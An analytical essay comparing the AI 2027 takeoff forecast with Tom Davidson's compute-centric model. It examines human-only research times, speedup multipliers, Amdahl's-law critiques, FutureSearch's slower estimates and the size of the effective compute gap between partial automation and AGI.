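The simulated medians for the individual steps add up to about nine months, but the median date for superintelligence is 13 months after the superhuman coder. The figures differ because the median of a total usually isn't the sum of the medians when the distributions are lopsided. Suppose two independent steps are each equally likely to take one, three or ten months. Each has a median of three months, so the medians sum to six, but the median total is 11 months because five of the nine possible combinations take at least that long. Each step in the forecast has a similar long tail of slow outcomes, and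 a delay in any step delays superintelligence.

All this uncertainty comes from the human-only times. Kokotajlo and Lifland did not have time to model their uncertainty about the multipliers, so they fixed them at 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 in every run. Including that uncertainty would have widened the intervals further.

### Where the human-only times come from

For the four years from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what the coder might lack.

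| What the coder lacks | Probability | Human-only time (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | 15% | None |
| Skills that take no more compute to train than the coder did | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| Skills that take more compute to train | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |
| Something that needs a scientific advance | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |

The superhuman coder might already have all or nearly all the skills needed for AI research, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard to automate. Great engineers and great scientists may use much the same skills to plan and to notice when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know.

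If the coder lacks some skills, developers would have to build training environments that teach them. In these, an AI might practise managing a team of coders, replicating a paper or predicting the result of an experiment. Such work is hard to score because there is often no known right answer. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that some coding is also hard to score, such as writing code that captures what a scientist intended, and that developers will have found a way to train for it by this point.

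Automating research might require solving a scientific problem that coding does not pose, such as learning from very little data. AI 2027 expects people to need years, not decades, to overcome a barrier like that, because many similar ones have fallen in the past decade. It also considers such a barrier less likely if a superhuman coder exists in March 2027, since most obstacles large enough to prevent automated research that year would, in its view, also have prevented the coder.

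Without the 15% case, a direct mixture of the other three cases has a median of about 3.7 years (own calculation). AI 2027 approximates this mixture with a lognormal distribution that has a median of four years and a long tail of high values.

The 19 years come from the formula for returns to software research, applied to the value of the AI's work. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the field will have accumulated about ten years of research, at its 2025 pace, by the time AI can do the job of the company's median researcher. People would need about five more years to reach a superhuman AI researcher, which would bring the total to 15 years of research, 1.5 times as much.

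AI 2027 defines the gap between the best human researcher and a superintelligent AI researcher as twice the gap between the median researcher and the best, on a log scale. Getting from the median to the best multiplies cumulative research by 1.5, so the next step multiplies it by 1.5², or 2.25. That raises the total from 15 years to 33.75, which would take people about 19 more years. This implies an r of about 4. If people needed ten years instead of five to get from the median researcher to the best, the next step would take them 60 years.

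For superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how many more jumps of that size are needed. Outclassing a whole field instead of one company takes a little less than one jump. Extending the lead from AI research to every other cognitive task takes about half a jump, because they expect most of the skill to carry over. They use a median of 1.5 jumps and an 80% interval from 0.3 to 7.5. With every input at its median, the formula gives 80 years, close to the 95 in the simulation. The number of jumps is an exponent, so the estimate rises steeply as that number grows. At 7.5 jumps, with everything else at its median, people would need nearly 15,000 years (own calculations). Kokotajlo and Lifland think the published upper end of a million years is probably too high.

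### Where the multipliers come from

With a superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the coding part of research to go about 100 times as fast. Research as a whole speeds up far less, since people still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. They estimate what a company could do with almost unlimited coding labour:

| Effect of a superhuman coder | Speedup |
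|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 |
| Running more elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots, because all the coders are copies of one another | 0.8 to 1 |

The largest effect comes from how companies divide their compute among teams. Suppose the best team has 20% of the compute. Today, giving that team all of it might make the team only 1.5 times as fast, because chips would sit idle while people wrote code. If superhuman coders could write the code almost instantly, the team could use all the compute and go about five times as fast.

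The factors multiply to 5.8. The superhuman coder would also help somewhat with choosing experiments, which would raise the number. But a similar calculation gives an implausibly high result for the superhuman AI researcher, which suggests that this method overestimates. Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5 and call it a guess.

AI 2027 estimates the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier in three ways, two of which give 417 and 26. The estimate of 417 comes from extending the list of factors, mainly with improvements in research taste. The estimate of 26 is built up from survey answers and starts with the company's existing staff working 30 times as fast on the same chips. Based on informal polls about compute, AI 2027 estimates that this would make progress seven times as fast. Having 30 times as many workers multiplies that by 3, and making everyone as good as the best researcher multiplies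 it by another 2.5. AI 2027 then cuts the result by about half for lack of diversity.

The remaining estimate, 24, is based on an earlier survey in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their answers centred on a fivefold speedup in AI progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this to isolate the effect on software, since about half of AI progress comes from compute, then multiply by 2.5 for quality.

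AI 2027 discards the estimate of 417 because it "feels too high" and chooses 25. The five employees' answers are a better reason to distrust 417. When they estimated the speedup one factor at a time, their numbers multiplied to about 14, nearly three times their direct answer, which suggests that multiplying a list of plausible gains produces overestimates. But the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 comes from the same kind of list. If it is too high by the same factor, the coder's multiplier is about 2, and the step to a superhuman AI researcher takes about 0.7 years instead of 0.4 (own calculation).

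The agreement between 26 and 24 is also weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent, because both include the same factor of 2.5. This factor comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey, between November 2024 and March 2025, of eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher than if everyone were as good as its median researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed a factor of 4, and the median answer was 6.25. They assume that moving from today's mix of staff to all-best staff captures half of this gain on a log scale, which gives a factor of √6.25 = 2.5.

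The 250 also relies on answers from the same eight people. Their median answer for research taste, excluding engineering, was 3.25. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human as the best is above the median, so its taste should multiply the 25 by 3.25², or roughly 10. The same reasoning would give a further factor of about 18 for superintelligence, but Kokotajlo and Lifland reduce this to 8 to allow for diminishing returns, bringing the total to 2,000.

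The result depends on guesses by eight friends about companies that have never existed, which is thin evidence. If they had put the effect of taste at 2, a superintelligent AI researcher's multiplier would be 100. The last two steps would then take about 0.8 years together instead of 0.46, assuming superintelligence is still eight times faster than that researcher (own calculation).

Squaring the survey answer also assumes that the differences seen among people continue far beyond the best of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that it would be a coincidence if the best living human were exactly at the limit of research taste. With a thousand or a million Earths, someone would probably have much better taste, and they guess about ten times better. AI developers can also change things that evolution could not easily change, such as brain size or how the brain learns. Kokotajlo and Lifland call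 this reasoning highly speculative. It suggests that better taste than any human's is likely possible, but it is weak evidence of how much better.

The highest multiplier has a fairly small effect on the timeline. If it stopped rising at 250, the last step would take 0.38 years instead of 0.16 (own calculation).

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If a tenth of the work gets no faster, the whole process can go at most ten times as fast. In the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, its author applies the law to AI research. Suppose research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI becomes better than people at 190 of them but gives no real help with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can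 go at most 100 times as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland object that Amdahl's law assumes researchers keep doing the same work. They imagine an AI that has superb research taste but can't help carry out experiments, which takes up half of researchers' time. Under the law, this AI could at most double the speed of research. But if it chose experiments that each taught researchers five times as much, progress could more than double even though every experiment took as long as before. The critic accepts that excellent choices can make up for some slow steps, but maintains that the slowest step can still hold up a complex process.

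Commenters answered more directly that a superhuman AI researcher is, by definition, at least as good as the best people at all of the research, so it could help even with the ten activities the critic assumed it couldn't. Even if it only matched people at those ten, it would do them 30 times as fast, which raises the limit from 100 to 3,000. The critic conceded that he had misunderstood the milestones and agreed that his disagreement was mostly about the human-only times. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's*, he still found the very high multipliers hard to accept but said his intuition might be wrong.

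The definition makes the multiplier of 25 easier to defend by making the milestone harder to reach. An AI that is superb at 190 activities and poor at ten is not yet a superhuman AI researcher, and fixing those ten weaknesses is part of the four years of human-only work before the milestone. Whether four years is enough depends on what counts as AI research. When the critic asked, one of the forecasters said AI research covers everything researchers and engineers at AI companies do to make AI better at AI research, probably excluding data collection. He added that he hadn't put much effort into defining the range.

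Amdahl's law still applies to the superhuman coder, which automates only part of the job. *When Decades Become Days*, a later essay by the same critic, points out that engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code, and that a fivefold speedup would require automating well over 80% of the work unless AI helped in other ways. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute most of the coder's fivefold speedup to getting more out of each chip, and only a small part to saved working time. Their estimate therefore avoids the 80% requirement, but the size of each gain is still a guess.

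One commenter compared AI research with pure mathematics, which needs hardly any compute. They argued that a billion fast copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians would probably speed up mathematics more than a thousandfold, even though mathematics, like AI research, consists of many different activities. If AI research is different, they said, it is because experiments need chips. They considered the important question to be whether much better research taste and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful, and thought the answer was yes. One of the forecasters replied that their analysis already accounts for such bottlenecks, though they remain very uncertain.

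### A century of research in a year

The human-only times add up to 118 years. *When Decades Become Days* describes what would have to go right for AI to do that much research in a year or so. It uses a multiplier of 2,500, the scenario's figure for superintelligence. AI could reach it by choosing experiments ten times as well, learning five times as much from each, avoiding bugs that would have ruined half of them, and running them on 1/25 of the compute. The forecast needs something like all of these improvements, any one of which would be remarkable.

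The essay's stronger objection is that some kinds of learning can't be sped up. Waymo has tested its self-driving cars on real roads for many years. When it rented a parking lot in San Francisco, the idle cars honked at one another through the night, which apparently nobody on the development team had foreseen. In AI 2027, research happens almost entirely inside the company's data centres, so AI would have to become superhuman at business strategy and biology with little chance to run a business or get help from biologists.

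This matters most for the step from superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence, which assumes that skill at AI research carries over to everything else. A LessWrong commenter thought that such an important assumption needed more argument. One of the forecasters replied that an AI able to manage long and varied research projects would have general skills that transfer well, and that an AI that learns from very little data could quickly pick up whatever else it needed. He admitted that they had not justified the point thoroughly because they "didn't get around to it".

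If the transfer merely took more research than AI 2027 assumes, the forecast would change little. Doubling the median number of jumps from 1.5 to 3 raises the human-only time from 80 years to about 350, but at multipliers of 250 and above this adds less than six months (own calculation). But the multiplier shouldn't be applied to real-world feedback, because a clinical trial or a year of running a company takes about as long no matter how clever the researchers are. This makes the forecast much less convincing for AI that excels at everything than for AI that excels at AI research.

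The critic also cites Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even when one allows for Hofstadter's law. A commenter replied that delays would slow human researchers too, so they cancel out of the multiplier and affect only the human-only times, which are already long. That reply is fair for the later steps, but the human-only time from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher is four years, which is not especially long. Some delays also affect only AI, such as the time a company needs to adopt a new system throughout its research.

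### Judgment and the slower forecasts from FutureSearch

Kokotajlo and Lifland say they rely on intuition because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate takeoff speeds conclusively. Lifland told AXRP that the human-only times are the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Some of the inputs are Kokotajlo's and some are Lifland's, and they had no time to estimate each one independently. They describe the result as closer to Kokotajlo's view, though both find it plausible.

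They also asked forecasters from the company FutureSearch for their own estimates:

| Step | Kokotajlo and Lifland: calendar years | FutureSearch: calendar years (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 0.3 | 0.55 (0 to 2.1), from four forecasters |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 0.3 | 1 (0.1 to 2.1), from three forecasters |

FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay, 2025) gives several reasons to expect slower progress. Real-world experiments can take weeks, months or years to produce results, and researchers need a lot of context about their organisation and the world. FutureSearch also doubted that a leading AI developer would devote most of its resources to AI for its own use, since OpenAI at the time talked more about consumer revenue than about transformative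 AI. A longer takeoff would also give governments more time to step in.

FutureSearch's forecasters expect the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher to take more than three times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland do, even though they put the human-only time at 11.5 years, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19. Dividing human-only time by calendar time gives an average multiplier of about 12 for FutureSearch and about 63 for Kokotajlo and Lifland (own calculation, rough because it divides one median by another). FutureSearch's average is less than half the multiplier of 25 that Kokotajlo and Lifland assign to AI at the start of that step.

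Both sets of forecasts are conditional on the superhuman coder arriving early. Schwarz's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives 2033 as FutureSearch's own median for that milestone.

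## The two forecasts cover different stretches of progress

Davidson's three-year takeoff ends when AI could automate every cognitive task. AI 2027's one-year takeoff begins with a superhuman coder, while people still direct the research, and ends with superintelligence. The two periods overlap only from when AI can automate coding to when it can automate all of AI research. Comparing their lengths therefore tells us little about how fast each forecaster expects AI to improve at each stage.

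In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander extends Davidson's forecast to superintelligence. He gives about three years from AI that can do 20% of jobs to AI that can do all of them, then up to another year to significantly superhuman AI. The total is up to four years, compared with one year in AI 2027, but Davidson's forecast starts from much weaker AI.

### One line of milestones

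AI 2027's milestones mostly concern AI research, so Davidson's forecast for research is the better match. In his simulation, the median time from AI that could automate 20% of research tasks to AI that could automate all of them is 4.3 years. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gave about a 10% chance that this would take less than one year, 30% less than three, and 70% less than ten.

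Davidson compares AI with a human professional, but a superhuman AI researcher has to match the best researcher at a leading company and work 30 times as fast. It therefore probably arrives somewhat later than AI that could automate all research tasks. The table puts both at the same point, which makes Davidson's forecast look slightly faster than it is.

AI 2027 has no milestone for AI that can do every job in the economy. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect abilities outside AI research to improve rapidly too, but with varying delays. AGI in Davidson's sense therefore probably falls between their milestones for a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence.

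| Milestone | Davidson | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI could automate 20% of research tasks | Research takeoff starts | Before the takeoff forecast starts |
| Superhuman coder | 2.0 to 4.0 years later (own calculation, explained below) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| AI could automate all research tasks, or superhuman AI researcher | 0.3 to 2.3 years later (own calculation) | July 2027, four months later |
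| AI could automate all cognitive tasks in the economy | Economy-wide takeoff ends | No separate milestone |
| Superintelligence | Probably less than a year after AGI | April 2028, nine months after the superhuman AI researcher |

### From AGI to superintelligence

In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson guesses that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year unless people deliberately slowed down. This was a side question for him, because he thought a fast takeoff was most likely to start in the run-up to AGI.

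Davidson's main reason is the speed of software progress. When he wrote, human researchers were already doubling the efficiency of AI software about once a year. AGI would multiply the labour available for software research more than tenfold. It would also need no sleep or leisure, might think much faster than people, and would be superhuman in some areas. He concluded that the first doubling after AGI would take a month or less.

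The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which 20,000 good researchers double software every two years, so a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson assumes that research will be 100 times harder by the time AGI arrives, which raises the figure to 4 million researcher-years. He also supposes that developers train AGI with 10^32 FLOP over four months, then use a tenth of the same computing power to run copies of it. At 10^16 FLOP per second for each copy, about 100 million AGIs could work on software.

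Davidson puts the first doubling at about a month, although dividing 4 million researcher-years by 100 million AGIs gives about two weeks (own calculation). He calls his assumptions conservative. If AGI took 10^36 FLOP to train without needing more compute to run, developers could run far more copies. He also guesses that each AGI would be about 60 times as productive at research as a person. But the calculation includes only labour, and he notes that computational experiments could become a bottleneck once doublings take a couple of weeks.

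AI 2027 implies a similar pace when AI takes over research. If human researchers would need one to two years to double software efficiency, a multiplier of 25 would cut this to two to four weeks (own calculation).

AI 2027 reaches this pace with far fewer AIs than Davidson's forecast. Its 50,000 agents, each working 30 times as fast as the best humans, amount to about 1.5 million researchers, compared with Davidson's 100 million AGIs. Fewer would be enough because research would have had less time to get harder by 2027. Davidson's hundredfold increase in difficulty corresponds to cumulative research growing by 23% a year for 20 years. Five years of the same growth would make research only about three times harder, so a doubling would take about 130,000 researcher-years. Without bottlenecks, 1.5 million researchers would finish that in about a month (own calculation).

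Davidson also expects a short wait because the world's stock of compute might be growing very quickly when AGI arrives. Years before then, AI could be helping to design chips, raise the output of existing factories and build new ones faster.

He listed several ways progress could be slower. Improvements to software or chips may have become much harder to find. Researchers may have to wait for expensive experiments, or repeat training runs that last for months. If AGI took less than 10^28 FLOP to train, developers might lack the compute to run enough copies to speed up research much. Companies might also adopt earlier AI too slowly for it to have improved chips by then. Even with the obstacles to software progress, he expected developers could build superintelligence within a year.

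This argument concerns how fast software would improve, but the summary doesn't estimate how much improvement superintelligence requires. Twelve monthly doublings would make software about 4,000 times better, or 3.6 OOMs (own calculation), a little less than the four OOMs of Davidson's best-guess effective FLOP gap. A year is plausible if superintelligence is about as far above AGI as AGI is above 20% automation. If it is much further, reaching it in a year would require each doubling to be faster than the last, or compute to grow as well.

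The simulation uses the date when the world could run ten billion AGIs as a different sign that AI has overtaken humanity. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, this date typically comes less than two years after the first AGI. But it is based on the number of AIs, and having many human-level AIs isn't the same as having one AI far better than any human.

Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that Davidson didn't design his main model to forecast progress after AI has fully automated AI research. Davidson and Houlden similarly note in their 2025 paper that the 2023 work includes the effects of partial automation, while the newer paper models software progress after full automation more carefully. Davidson's estimate of less than a year therefore has less modelling behind it than his three-year median.

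Davidson says the transition would "probably" take less than a year. AI 2027's median for roughly the same stretch is nine months, so the central estimates are compatible. But AI 2027 also allows for a much slower transition, while Davidson doesn't give a range.

The two forecasts also define superintelligence differently. Davidson defines it as AI that "very significantly surpasses humans" at about 100% of cognitive tasks, but doesn't quantify "very significantly". AI 2027 sets a numerical standard based on the gap between the best and the median professional in each field. Davidson's definition could be easier to meet, in which case the forecasts disagree somewhat despite their similar timings.

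The forecasts also have different starting points. Davidson's AGI may be a collection of narrow systems that can together do everything. He expected a single system better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks to follow very soon. AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher is stronger at research but may not yet be able to do other jobs, so the nine months in that forecast include time to master them.

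### Placing the superhuman coder on Davidson's scale

The stretch before full automation is harder to compare, because Davidson measures the share of tasks AI could automate and AI 2027 measures how much AI speeds up research. The *Takeoff speeds report* also defines a measure closer to AI 2027's, which is the time from when AI doubles the value of all cognitive work to when it multiplies that value by ten. Davidson expresses the value as the number of remote human workers needed to produce it. This measure still differs from AI 2027's because it covers the whole economy and counts work done instead of progress made.

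Davidson's automation formula provides a rough conversion for research. When AI automates a share x of tasks, the amount of research done per year rises by a factor between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^3. AI 2027 gives the superhuman coder a multiplier of 5. The formula reaches 5 at two points (own calculation):

- With the largest effect, 1 − x = 1/5^(1/3) = 0.58, so AI has automated about 42% of research tasks.
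- With the smallest effect, 1 − x = 1/5 = 0.2, so AI has automated 80%.

In Davidson's toy model, the time left until full automation is proportional to the square of the share still to automate. That share is 0.8 at the start of takeoff, when 4.3 years remain:

time left = 4.3 × (share still to automate ÷ 0.8)²

This gives 2.3 years at 42% and 0.27 years, or about three months, at 80%. AI 2027 predicts that the same stretch will take about four months.

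The low end would put the superhuman coder near the beginning of Davidson's headline takeoff, when AI may already be doing 40% of the tasks in AI research. At the high end, the superhuman coder arrives when most of his takeoff is over. Other ways of placing it fall in between:

| How to place the superhuman coder (own calculations) | Research tasks automated | Years left on Davidson's scale |
|---|---|---|
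| Largest effect of automation | 42% | 2.3 |
| Carrying out experiments is half of research | 50% | 1.7 |
| Davidson's own estimates of the speedup, extended to 5 | 75% | 0.4 |
| Smallest effect of automation | 80% | 0.3 |

The 50% row follows most directly from the definition of a superhuman coder, which is very good at running experiments but leaves people to choose most of them. The 50% figure is only an assumption, but it is consistent with the multiplier, since the formula allows a speedup of 2 to 8 times when AI has automated half the tasks.

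The 75% row extends Davidson's guesses of a 1.3-fold speedup at 20% automation and a 1.8-fold speedup at 40%. If that pattern holds, AI would need to automate about three quarters of research to make it five times as fast. Full automation would then be about five months away, nearly the same as in AI 2027. This method may place the coder too high on the scale, because the speedup from a given level of automation may grow as developers run more copies of better AI.

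Kokotajlo and Lifland provide some support for a high placement. They estimate that AI whose work is worth as much as the median company researcher's arrives up to three months before the superhuman coder, if the coder's research taste is as they expect. That could mean AI is close to doing the whole job at a professional level by the time the superhuman coder arrives. But they compare the total value of the work, and outstanding coding can make up for weaker taste, so their estimate doesn't show that AI could take over nearly every task.

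### How far the conversion can be trusted

The conversion assumes that progress speeds up in proportion to research. In Davidson's model, researchers get in each other's way, so making progress five times as fast takes more than five times as much research. If progress grew only with the square root of research effort, that speedup would take 25 times as much research. The superhuman coder would then fall between 66% and 96%, with less than ten months left (own calculation).

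It also assumes that AI automates tasks evenly as effective compute grows. This assumption is close to the simulation's best-guess scenario, where AI reaches 50% automation after crossing about 43% of the effective FLOP gap. With even spacing, AI would reach 50% after crossing about 38% of the gap (own calculation).

The upper figure of 2.3 years is also inconsistent, because it uses the largest effect of automation to place the coder within the crossing but the smallest to calculate the time left. Using the largest effect for both would cut the time left to about 1.2 years, if the whole crossing still took 4.3 years (own calculation). However, the toy model has no diminishing returns to research, and Davidson found that it matched the simulation with the smallest effect. The 2.3-year figure is therefore best read as a high estimate.

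### How much disagreement is left

On the research scale, Davidson's forecast takes 4.3 years to reach full automation and up to about another year to reach superintelligence, for a total of up to about 5.3 years. AI 2027 starts from the superhuman coder and reaches superintelligence in 1.1 years, a difference of up to about 4.2 years. Davidson's forecast takes 2.0 to 4.0 years to reach a superhuman coder, which accounts for between half and nearly all of that difference. The two forecasts disagree by the remaining 0.2 to 2.2 years about the stretch they both cover (own calculations, approximate because they add medians).

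Most of the remaining disagreement is about how long it takes to get from automated coding to automated research. The two forecasts nearly agree about this step if the superhuman coder belongs at 75% or 80% on Davidson's scale, but Davidson's forecast is about five times slower if it belongs at around 50%.

A fair comparison would also assume the same starting date. AI 2027 assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027, while Davidson's median date for full automation was 2043. An earlier arrival suggests that AGI needs less training compute, which makes takeoff faster in his model. When he lowered the median requirement from 10^36 FLOP to about 10^31, he gave about a 40% chance that the economy-wide takeoff would last less than a year. The median length of the research takeoff fell to 3.7 years, which would leave 0.2 to 2.0 years after the superhuman coder (own calculation). His median date for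 full automation was still 2033, so assuming a date as early as AI 2027's would probably further shorten the takeoff he forecasts.

The forecasts may also disagree about the years before the superhuman coder, which AI 2027 covers in a separate timelines forecast. AI 2027 was published in April 2025, and its scenario reaches the superhuman coder less than two years later. If AI could automate less than 20% of research tasks at publication, the scenario goes from 20% to a superhuman coder in under two years, compared with 2.0 to 4.0 years on Davidson's scale. Part of the difference in speed would then come before AI 2027's one-year takeoff, in its early date for the superhuman coder.

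## How much further AI has to improve: effective compute against years of human research

Davidson measures how far AI has to improve in effective compute. His best guess is that training AI that can perform all cognitive tasks takes four orders of magnitude more effective compute than training AI that can perform 20% of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland set no compute threshold and instead estimate how many years human researchers would need to make the same improvements without AI. Davidson's evidence for the size of his compute gap is weak, and his estimate of a three-year takeoff depends heavily on it. With a lower training requirement, or with growth rates measured since 2023, his method gives a takeoff of about one and a half to two years.

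### The evidence for four orders of magnitude

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson explains the effective FLOP gap with a picture from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined human abilities as a landscape and AI as a rising tide. Land under water stands for tasks that AI can already perform. In Davidson's version, each task has an area proportional to its economic value in 2020. The gap is how far the water has to rise to go from covering 20% of the land to covering all of it.

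The compute needed for AGI limits the size of the gap. Bio Anchors gives a median of 10^35 FLOP for AI that would transform the economy, and Davidson raises this to 10^36 for AGI because he thinks it is harder. When he wrote, the largest training run had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the gap could be at most about 12 orders of magnitude.

The weaknesses of existing AI lower that limit. Davidson doubted that a training run 300 times larger would produce AI that could perform 20% of tasks. He also noted that the economic value of AI had been doubling roughly every two years, while the largest training runs grew about tenfold in the same time. If existing AI could automate 1% of tasks and each doubling of that share took another OOM, AI would not reach 20% before about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. The gap from there to 10^36 FLOP would be at most 7.5 OOMs (own calculation).

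Davidson gave each kind of evidence a weight from 1 to 5:

| Evidence | Gap it suggests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for AGI | Upper limit only | 5 |
| What existing AI can't do | Lowers the upper limit | 3 |
| Differences between kinds of task | About 5 OOMs, at least 3 | 4 |
| Improvement within one kind of task | About 5 OOMs, at least 4 | 3 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
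| Brain size in different species | About 3 OOMs, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ in people | 2 to 3 OOMs, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

Part of the evidence on different kinds of task is an extrapolation of the GPT models' test scores, in which scores on the easiest test pass 90% four to five OOMs before scores on the hardest. Davidson reduced this gap to three OOMs because training methods had become more efficient, then added two because jobs vary more than tests do. He also compared GPT-1 with AlphaStar, an AI that learned to play the video game StarCraft II largely by trial and error. The two are about the same size, but AlphaStar took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to train. If some jobs require that kind of training and others don't, the compute needed could differ widely between them.

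For improvement within one kind of task, he relied on the visible difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had about 300 times as much effective compute. His "extremely rough sense" was that once AI could do 20% of language tasks, two more improvements of that size would let it do them all, which suggests a gap of about 5 OOMs. Go suggests a smaller gap, since AI needed only one to three OOMs to get from the level of an intermediate amateur to that of the best player in the world.

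Horizon length, a concept from Bio Anchors, is roughly how long an AI has to work on a problem before its developers can tell whether a change has made the AI better or worse. If ten-second problems were enough to train AI for 20% of tasks but AGI required month-long ones, training AGI would take about 5 orders of magnitude more compute. Davidson gives this little weight because the concept is debatable and he doesn't know which horizons either system would need.

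The evidence from human brains points to a much smaller gap. Studies suggest that people with 10% larger brains score about 4.5 points higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in brain size equals about 24 successive increases of 10%, so it would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. Davidson assumes that AI would gain as much from a tenfold increase in size, and that training compute grows with the square of size. The gap would then be 2 OOMs. He warns that this ignores how uneven AI's abilities are. For example, a calculator can instantly multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do.

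Companies may also find it hard to use AI for only part of a job. Davidson imagines an economy of 100 small tasks. Each job uses 90 of them, and reorganising a job around AI isn't practical until AI can do 80 of the 90. If AI masters the tasks in random order, it will be little use in any job until it can do most tasks, and soon afterwards it will be able to do nearly every job completely. In that case, AI would go from 20% to 100% with little extra training compute.

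Davidson calls these conclusions "very tentative". He would put the gap at two to three OOMs if training AGI took only 10^30 FLOP, and at five to six if it took 10^38 or more.

### Should the estimate be higher?

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's work argues that some of this evidence addresses the wrong question. The gap is the difference between the easiest and hardest useful tasks for AI. Progress at Go is weak evidence about that difference, because AI has passed the best humans at some tasks while barely starting on others. The reviewer would give much more weight to differences between kinds of task.

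The reviewer also objects to averaging lower bounds. If one argument shows that the gap is at least 4 OOMs, a second argument showing that it is at least 1 OOM shouldn't lower the estimate. Some of the differences may also need to be added together. If language tasks span 4 OOMs and tasks learned by trial and error need another 4, the full gap could exceed 8 OOMs.

The point about lower bounds is sound, and it makes the 2023 forecast look too fast. At Davidson's growth rates, an 8-OOM gap would take about 17 years to cross with human investment alone, or about seven with the 2.5-fold speedup from automation (own calculation). But the practical difficulty of automating part of a job suggests a faster takeoff than forecast, and the reviewer's argument doesn't refute this.

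### A lower training requirement

Some forecasters think that AGI will take far less than 10^36 FLOP to train. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson reran his simulation with a distribution whose median is about 10^31. The table shows the length of takeoff in years:

| Percentile | Economy, original | Economy, lower requirement | AI research, original | AI research, lower requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
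| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 6.1 | 14.6 | 9.1 |

Takeoff for the whole economy is shorter at every percentile, but for AI research the lower requirement mainly rules out the slowest takeoffs and hardly affects the fastest.

The requirement could also be lower because AI can make up for less training by thinking for longer. Davidson cites an OpenAI result on mathematics problems, in which generating 100 solutions and choosing the best improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. By the time developers could train AGI, they would have enough chips to run vast numbers of copies, and they could use those chips for a great deal of extra thinking. He estimates that this could cut the training needed for full automation by one to three OOMs, and including it made his best-guess date about five years earlier. His model left this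 effect out by default, but the reviewer argued for including it because developers would almost certainly use extra thinking to make up for less training.

If AGI's training requirement stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings AGI sooner. AI that can do 20% of tasks then needs less compute to train, so it arrives earlier and has more time to speed up the rest of the research. Expecting a slow takeoff therefore doesn't require expecting AGI to arrive late.

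### Newer growth rates

In early 2025, a forecaster made two changes to the interactive version of Davidson's model. One raised the yearly growth in effective compute from a factor of about 2.5 to about 12. The new figure combines Epoch AI's estimates that the physical compute in the largest training runs was growing four to five times a year and that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year.

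The forecaster also lowered the training requirement by extrapolating from existing AI. They guessed that the best AI of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and estimated that o1 had used about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% automation takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Extrapolating from o1 on that basis gives a requirement of about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude below Davidson's best guess.

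| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original interactive model | About 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

In the central scenario, AI could automate at least 20% of AI research by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027, and all of it by the end of 2028, so going from 20% to full automation takes about two years. The forecaster expected progress to be fastest around and after full automation, with effective compute growing by about 10 orders of magnitude in two years.

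The forecaster admitted that the guess of 2.5% was hard to support with data, but considered the results somewhat robust to other guesses. In one alternative scenario, the AI of 2024 could automate 10% of AI research, the gap is narrower and growth stays fast, so full automation comes by the end of 2026. In another, it could automate only 1%, the gap is wider and growth slows sharply, so full automation comes in the mid-2030s. The update keeps Davidson's gap of 6 OOMs in the central scenario, so better data on growth has not made the size of the gap more certain.

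A simpler calculation isolates the effect of faster growth. If effective compute grew 12-fold each year, it would gain 1.08 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year and cross a 4-OOM gap in 3.7 years. If automation shortened this by a factor of 2.5, as in Davidson's simulations, takeoff would last about a year and a half (own calculation).

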